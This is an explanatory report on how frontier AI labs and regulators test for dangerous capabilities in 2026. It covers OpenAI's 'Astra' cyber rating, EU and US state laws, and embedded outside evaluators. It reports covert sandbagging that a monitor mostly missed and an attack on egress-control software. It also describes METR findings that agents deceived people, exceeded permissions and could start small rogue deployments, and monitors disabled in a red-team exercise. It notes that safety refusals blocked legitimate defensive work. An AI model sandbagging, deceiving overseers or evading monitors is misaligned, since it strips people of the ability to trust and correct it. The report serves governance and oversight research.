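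On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1.

Some of the evidence was strong. In one assessment, OpenAI gave Astra the source code for a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and used them to run its own commands outside the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the official version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system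 within 12 hours.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known flaws, was weaker evidence because Astra may have remembered some of the flaws from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

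The outside security firm Irregular found more limited capabilities. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven most difficult, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not argue that one browser and one operating system were too few to meet the threshold, although its wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", would have allowed that argument. This counts against the suspicion that companies always interpret doubtful evidence in their own favour.

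OpenAI also had reasons to welcome the result. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the company considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue. A model that can find flaws in a hardened browser is valuable to the people who fix them. OpenAI's handling of Astra is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a danger with no commercial use, such as self-exfiltration.

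### Which delays the rating caused

Because of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already paused much of its work when it reached its conclusion about Astra. The company's posts of August 18 and September 1 make it possible to tell most of the pauses apart.

| What OpenAI paused | When | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident in July | Hugging Face incident |
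| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | For two weeks after the incident | Hugging Face incident |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | From August 7, with a significant number of tasks still paused on August 18 | Possible Critical rating |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Higher safety and security standards, and more evidence of alignment |

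OpenAI would therefore have paused training for two weeks even if Astra had scored badly at hacking. The rating led to narrower restrictions on work with Astra, some of which continued under the new rules. This was consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a company that already has a plan for its safeguards may hardly need to stop.

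OpenAI has not said how much of Astra's total delay was due to each of the two causes. A spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. But in August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The rating can account for at most the 27 days between August 7 and the release on September 3, and probably accounts for less, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time to prepare the launch anyway.

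Days before OpenAI announced its pause on August 18, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may not have been less careful, since a company with better safeguards has less need to pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing the length of a delay in advance. Outsiders would need to see those standards beforehand to judge whether the time had been enough.

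### Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra two days after it confirmed the rating. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. By then, OpenAI had already done most of the work the rating required, so confirming it left much less to do than it would have in early August.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the company's separate filters and monitoring. Refusals can also hurt defenders. Forlini reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to respond to the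 July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement. The model found the cause of 78% of 41 real bugs in the company's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, but this score was below OpenAI's warning level. The company also noted that strong results on small training tasks did not show that Astra could run the training of a frontier model. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to judgement.

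The model's ability to hide what it can do makes these negative rulings less certain. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Astra underperformed without being told to. But OpenAI's ruling on self-improvement depends partly on scores that were not high enough, and such scores are weaker evidence when a model can hide its ability.

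### The proposal to measure models by perplexity

Each of these decisions depended on a company's own tests, thresholds and judgement. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

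To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one word or part of a word at a time and records the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. For N predictions with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

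With this measure, nobody would have to decide in advance whether to look for hacking, deception or biological weapons, so a company could not avoid a limit by leaving a danger off its list. The test is also cheap and does not require anyone to attack a server or grow a virus.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

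These objections are strong if perplexity is the only measure. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools and finish long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore spend more on that training and produce a model that is much better at hacking but has the same perplexity. It could also deliberately make its model predict the test passages badly to stay under the limit. Perplexity also depends on how text is divided into words and parts of words, so companies would have to agree on a common method.

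Perplexity might still be useful as a trigger for other tests. Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, whether or not anyone suspected a new danger. Companies could agree to do the same whenever perplexity fell by a set amount, and after a set amount of reinforcement learning. Even with a shared trigger, they would still need to agree on which dangers the full assessment had to cover.

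### What outsiders cannot see

The publicly known cases are a biased sample of how companies behave near a threshold. Outsiders can judge a company's response to a worrying result only if the company ran the test and disclosed the result. Companies are also more likely to publicise decisions that make them look careful.

Suppose companies get 100 results close to a threshold and handle half of them well and half badly. If they disclose 90% of the cases they handled well and 10% of the others, the public will see 45 good decisions and 5 bad ones. The companies will appear to have acted well 90% of the time when the true figure is 50%. Because companies may disclose selectively, a series of cautious announcements is poor evidence about the decisions that nobody announced.

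Disclosure also exposes a company to criticism that a more secretive one avoids. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had published both its rules and the model's rating. Anthropic itself disclosed that it found its ruling on Opus 4.6 uncomfortably subjective. If critics criticize only what companies disclose, they may encourage companies to write vaguer rules and publish less.

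OpenAI released Astra although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not directly tested whether the model would succeed in evading monitoring. According to Astra's system card, AISI found that the model had abilities that could help it do so, but had limited time and did not complete its tests of whether monitors could catch the model misbehaving during long tasks.

The same document describes a test that comes close to self-exfiltration. OpenAI asked Astra to break through software similar to some that OpenAI itself uses, including three programs that control what can leave a network. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, including one of those three programs, compared with 1 of 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it has further layers of protection around this software. The company counted the result as evidence about cybersecurity. It did not have to decide whether Astra could exfiltrate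 its own weights, because its framework has no threshold for that.

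## What the law requires companies to test for

The law covers self-exfiltration in general terms, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for it. The European Union expects developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that copied its own weights out of OpenAI's servers would fit either description, but neither law specifies which experiment OpenAI should run to test for this.

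New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled largely on California's. The table compares the four laws on the points that matter most to a company deciding whether to look for a danger.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the dangers? | Four that companies must always assess, plus a duty to look for others | Three, in its definition of catastrophic risk | The same three | The same three |
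| Does it set the quality of the tests? | Yes, usually "at least the state of the art" | No | No, but companies must describe their approach in detail | No |
| Who checks? | The EU's AI Office | The attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | An outside auditor each year from 2028, and the attorney general |
| What if a company doesn't look? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and limits on sale | Up to $1 million per violation, if it broke its own framework or misled people | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on the same grounds | As in New York, and also for skipping the audit |

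### The EU's list of dangers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models could cause "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a company can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

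According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks, using past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

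OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can construct a suitable test, whereas the Code applies the precautionary principle to risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Under the Code, companies should also consider where AI research is heading. The lack of a mature test for self-replication would be a reason for caution under this approach.

For each risk it identifies, a company must run evaluations, work out how the harm could happen and estimate how likely and severe it is. It runs lighter tests throughout development, at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. It must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market. If the risk isn't acceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. This comes close to reversing the burden of proof, because a company that hasn't examined a named danger hasn't finished the process required before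 it sells the model.

The Code often requires methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, as it might for a weak model. For full evaluations, the Code requires elicitation good enough to limit the chance that a test understates what the model can do. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI reportedly gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o.

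Companies must usually bring in independent outside evaluators as well. They are exempt if the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption could apply to tests for self-exfiltration, since few outsiders know how a company stores its weights.

An easy test of self-exfiltration may qualify as "state of the art" if no leading company has run a realistic one. Companies also still decide where to set their risk tiers and how much risk to accept, so two companies could assess the same four dangers and hold their models to quite different standards.

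The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the largest fine would be €300 million. The power to evaluate could matter more than the fines, because it lets the AI Office run tests that a company chose not to run.

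The office may struggle to do this often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If the office learned of a breach that way, it is even less likely to hear about a test that a manager turned down.

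The Code does give the office some information without a request. A company must hand over its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same for each update. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons. An official who reads these records could notice that a promised test never happened.

### California's reliance on company frameworks

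SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

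- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list covers a model that attacks a power grid by itself but not one that helps a human hacker do so. It leaves out manipulation. It also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a company could argue that a model that only gathers published biology creates no catastrophic risk.

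SB 53 doesn't require a particular test for any of these dangers. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds, assesses models against them and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, and their results. If the framework doesn't include a test for self-exfiltration, the developer may have no result to summarise.

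California goes further than a rule about market access by requiring the framework to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. This could reveal a danger before the company sells the model. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a danger it did not test for could go unreported.

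The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. They don't have to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so researchers can test for deception without creating a duty to report every instance they find.

Other parts of the incident definition are narrow. An escape of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself onto someone else's server and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to tell the state. Breaking into another firm's systems is not enough either, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

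The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write further rules. Under the final version, a state department recommends updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but has no specific duty to review the list of dangers. Adding manipulation to that list would probably take a new law.

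### What New York and Illinois added

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies most of California's wording but requires companies to describe their approach "in detail". It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including new reporting requirements. The office could plausibly use this power to make companies publish how many attempts they gave a model at each test and how long the testing took, which would make it harder for them to present a rushed test as thorough.

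An earlier version of the law would have prohibited the release of models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Lawmakers replaced that version before it took effect. The ban might have kept some dangerous models off the market, but it would also have meant that an unwelcome test result could block a release. Without strong rules on testing, it could have given companies another reason not to test for dangerous capabilities.

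Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish and follow a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor must describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for this, but the company can require the auditor to work on its premises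 and can restrict note-taking.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to a test in which a model tries to copy its weights out of a replica of the company's servers. If a manager cancels the test to save money, an auditor should be able to find that out. If the company commits only to "appropriate evaluations", the auditor has little to check the decision against. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company should have committed to more.

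Auditors must also be independent. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays its auditor every year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions, and state officials also have a right only to a redacted copy.

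It is also unclear who will be able to do the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the delay until 2028 gave people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory while lawmakers are still learning about their pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

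### How the law widened OpenAI's list

OpenAI's two frameworks show how a legal list can change the way a company categorizes risks. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote with the EU Code and California's law in mind, uses the Code's four categories and the same threshold for harm as California's definition. The company's own Preparedness Framework divides the same risks into different categories.

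| Danger | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU Code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Named | Named only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Partly covered by Research Categories | Named | Named |
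| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Named | Not named |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Not one of the four | Not named |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the EU published the Code. The state laws don't name manipulation, so its return in the newer document is almost certainly due to the EU. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement separately, although none of the four laws requires it to.

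Manipulation does not yet have the same standing as biology, despite being on a legal list. OpenAI prefers to monitor it after release, which is hard to reconcile with the Code. The Code calls for evaluations of every systemic risk a company identifies, and it always counts manipulation as one. The AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI which manipulation tests it ran before releasing Astra and whether they were state of the art.

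### Whether these laws reward vague promises

A law that holds companies to their own frameworks can punish the more careful company. Suppose one company promises to give each new model 200 attempts at copying its weights out of a replica server, but runs out of time after 150. Another promises "appropriate testing for loss of control" and makes 10 attempts. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the first company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and the second has an 18% chance. Yet the first has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second has probably complied. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to make its next framework vaguer.

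There are some signs of this pressure. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific rule about safeguards. And less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced several firm promises with non-binding goals. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason and had already begun in 2024 to loosen its promise to pause.

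When the law names a danger such as manipulation, a company can't escape the duty to assess it by editing its own framework. The company can still describe its tests vaguely, but EU officials have the advantage of being able to compare those tests with a standard the company didn't write.

Supporters of the American approach reasonably reply that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues. Publication also shows when a company weakens its promises. In all three states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the old and new versions.

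The penalties for false statements help too. The company that made 10 attempts could not safely claim to have tested its model thoroughly. But the laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company can more easily believe in good faith that its model is harmless if nobody has tested it. Courts could close this gap by ruling that it is unreasonable to reassure the public about a danger without testing for it. Companies would then have to either run the tests or stop offering the reassurance.

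It is less certain whether anyone would catch a false statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely. The audits required in Illinois address some of this criticism, but California does not require them.

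The fines are also small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of a company choosing a weak test, an inspector had a 10% chance of exposing it, and the penalty had to exceed $144 million to deter the company. The EU's maximum fine exceeds that amount for any company with more than about $4.8 billion in annual turnover. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter such a company only through bad publicity, unless the state could prove many violations.

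The reply therefore works better against misleading promises than against missing tests. States could narrow the gap without writing the tests themselves by requiring each framework to list, for every danger in the legal definition, which test the company will run before release or why it will run none. A company could still choose an easy test for self-exfiltration, but it would have to name the test, and experts could say publicly that it was too easy.

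### How California is carrying out its law

Much depends on choices that officials have not yet made. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, examined SB 53 a little over a year after Newsom signed it and described the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims.

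The report's open questions include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. Of these, the level of detail matters most for the choice of tests. If California accepts a framework that promises "appropriate evaluations", other companies will learn that this is enough. The same wording could then spread to New York and Illinois, whose laws are based on California's.

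Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but don't think the current law is enough. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The need for information is consistent with the narrow definition of an incident, which could leave out even an escape of model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for automated AI research, but the state's definition doesn't name that danger.

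Few people understand this subject well enough to check companies, and many of them move between government, research and industry. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. Such moves can give the state some of the expertise it needs, but they also mean officials may be judging tests designed by former colleagues.

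### The US government's voluntary tests

The federal government has no comparable law on dangerous-capability tests. In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The framework followed an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, and models are meant to be tested before release.

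The White House chose hacking as the danger its programme tests for, and participation is voluntary. A company could therefore cooperate fully without the government learning whether its model can help make a virus or hide its abilities. Companies already have a commercial reason to measure hacking skill. The programme may improve those tests, but it does little to test for the dangers that companies are most likely to neglect.

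Even when testing is voluntary, a company that depends on the government for contracts or export permission may find it hard to refuse an informal request. The White House reportedly made such a request in September, asking that US authorities test new models before the UK institute does. But these requests leave the public with no list of required tests and no way to know whether a company passed.

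### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding federal rules in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

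These rules would address two weaknesses in the state laws. A power to block training would apply before release, when a model might already be able to copy itself out of its developer's servers. The waiting period would allow time for slow studies. An eight-week (56-day) laboratory trial of biological uplift could just fit into the shortest wait if the company had the laboratory and participants ready.

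David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, Axios reported in December. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic already has testing teams and outside reviewers, and a smaller competitor would have to pay for them from much lower revenue. The three states limit this problem by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same.

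Even with such an exemption, large companies could also benefit if Congress copied the leading labs' own lists of dangers. That would make the labs' existing choices the legal standard and require little that they don't already do. Self-exfiltration would still have no threshold of its own. One way to judge whether companies have captured a testing law is to check whether it makes them run any expensive test they had previously decided against.

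## How outside evaluators and employees can widen the search

An outside evaluator can look for dangers a company has left off its list, but it usually needs the company's permission. Without permission, it can study models whose weights anyone can download, as METR did in 2025 with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. It can also use a released model like any other customer, with the model's refusals and filters in place. To test an unreleased model, or one with weakened safeguards, it has to reach an agreement with the developer.

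A company's agreement with outside evaluators settles who does the evaluation, what question they ask, which version of the model they see, how long they have and what they may publish. The company can use any of these terms to narrow the search and still report truthfully that outsiders tested its model.

### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) explains the company's principles for third-party assessments and includes excerpts from its contracts. According to the post, OpenAI invites the evaluators and by default gives them models it intends to release. If a test requires more, OpenAI can provide a model with reduced safeguards or let evaluators read a model's written reasoning. For GPT-5, it coordinated outside tests of autonomy, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. The outside teams used their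 own methods, so they had more freedom over how to test than over which capabilities to test for.

The publication terms are stricter. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check facts. One contract excerpt treats everything an evaluator learns from a model as confidential if the model isn't public yet when the evaluator wants to publish. An evaluator who found that an internal model could copy its own weights would need OpenAI's written approval to tell anyone. In another excerpt, the terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator might not be able to explain why they have said nothing.

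Some secrecy is reasonable, because an evaluator that holds the details of an unreleased model is an attractive target for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. But a company can protect these details without controlling whether the evaluator may publish its conclusion.

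Evaluators can also review a company's methods instead of running their own tests. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them and asked outsiders, including METR, to criticise the experiments. OpenAI changed some of the experiments in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. If companies did this for every outside review, they could not drop a test that an evaluator had recommended without saying so publicly.

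Outside evaluators are often limited most by time. When OpenAI released Astra, the UK AI Security Institute had not finished testing whether monitors could catch the model misbehaving. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that METR, Apollo Research (a British organisation that studies deceptive AI) and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, but what counts as adequate is open to dispute.

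### Why a test shortly before release comes too late

OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face breach to a research model that it never planned to release. A rule requiring outsiders to test every model before release would not have covered that model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this incident to argue that testing only the finished model is inadequate, and gives three general reasons.

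A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check those. A model may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is called evaluation awareness.

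According to a forum post by Ivanov, the outside evaluator Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator with deeper access can look at records of the model's real work, where it had less reason to suspect a test, or examine its internal workings.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made a similar case eighteen months before the breach. It pointed out that thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, that employees can misuse it in secret, and that a model with unintended goals could try to take its own weights while still in training. Crash tests before sale work for cars because a car is mostly dangerous to people who use it or meet it on the road, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still in the developer's data centre. METR still considered tests before release necessary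 to prevent misuse by customers, but it also wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before staff used a model widely.

Internal models can also run with fewer protections than the public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that labs had not always switched on their internal safeguards, and that published evaluations may not represent how models are used in practice (reported in Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Anthropic has acknowledged that when Claude models broke into three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring it applies to public versions. Readers would have learned little about that risk from a report on the released product.

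The UK AISI has suggested timing tests by how much the risk may have changed. Evaluators would test again when a model in training beat the previous best on general benchmarks, when a released model received an important new tool, or when someone outside the company found a way to draw more capability from it. This would catch more than a single test before launch, but outside evaluators would need the company to tell them when a model in training had beaten the previous best.

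### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment did not depend on any company's launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

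METR found that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own systems) and incidents companies reported to it privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

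A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty evading the monitors because they need to reason in writing on hard tasks.

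This was reassuring in May but less so by September, when OpenAI reported that a monitor had missed most of Astra's covert sandbagging. That result came from a different company, task and monitor, so it does not refute METR's conclusion about earlier models. But it shows how quickly an outside assessment can go out of date, which supports METR's view that such assessments should be periodic.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is probably the best example so far of outsiders widening the search. OpenAI had no threshold for replication and only studied long-range autonomy, but METR examined what OpenAI's agents could do if they combined such abilities with deception. METR could also compare four companies, which no internal team can do.

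The companies still had some control. METR gave each one a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to a summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies also took part voluntarily, so one with more to hide could have declined.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have had different limits. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR (2026) confirmed that Anthropic also shared the full report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A reviewer who sees both versions can tell whether a company has cut something that weakens its case. However, Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research relied heavily on private evidence, and METR's review did not assess whether Anthropic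 was right to leave that evidence out.

### The September 2026 promises and what has begun

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to give them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cites calls for embedding evaluators from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Companies separately signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this commitment is looser and less detailed about access.

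Anthropic began first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological dangers, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. METR has since published an assessment, listed on its website, of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

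OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

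Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. The table compares the arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | "Employee-like" access; METR publishes its results |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
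| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

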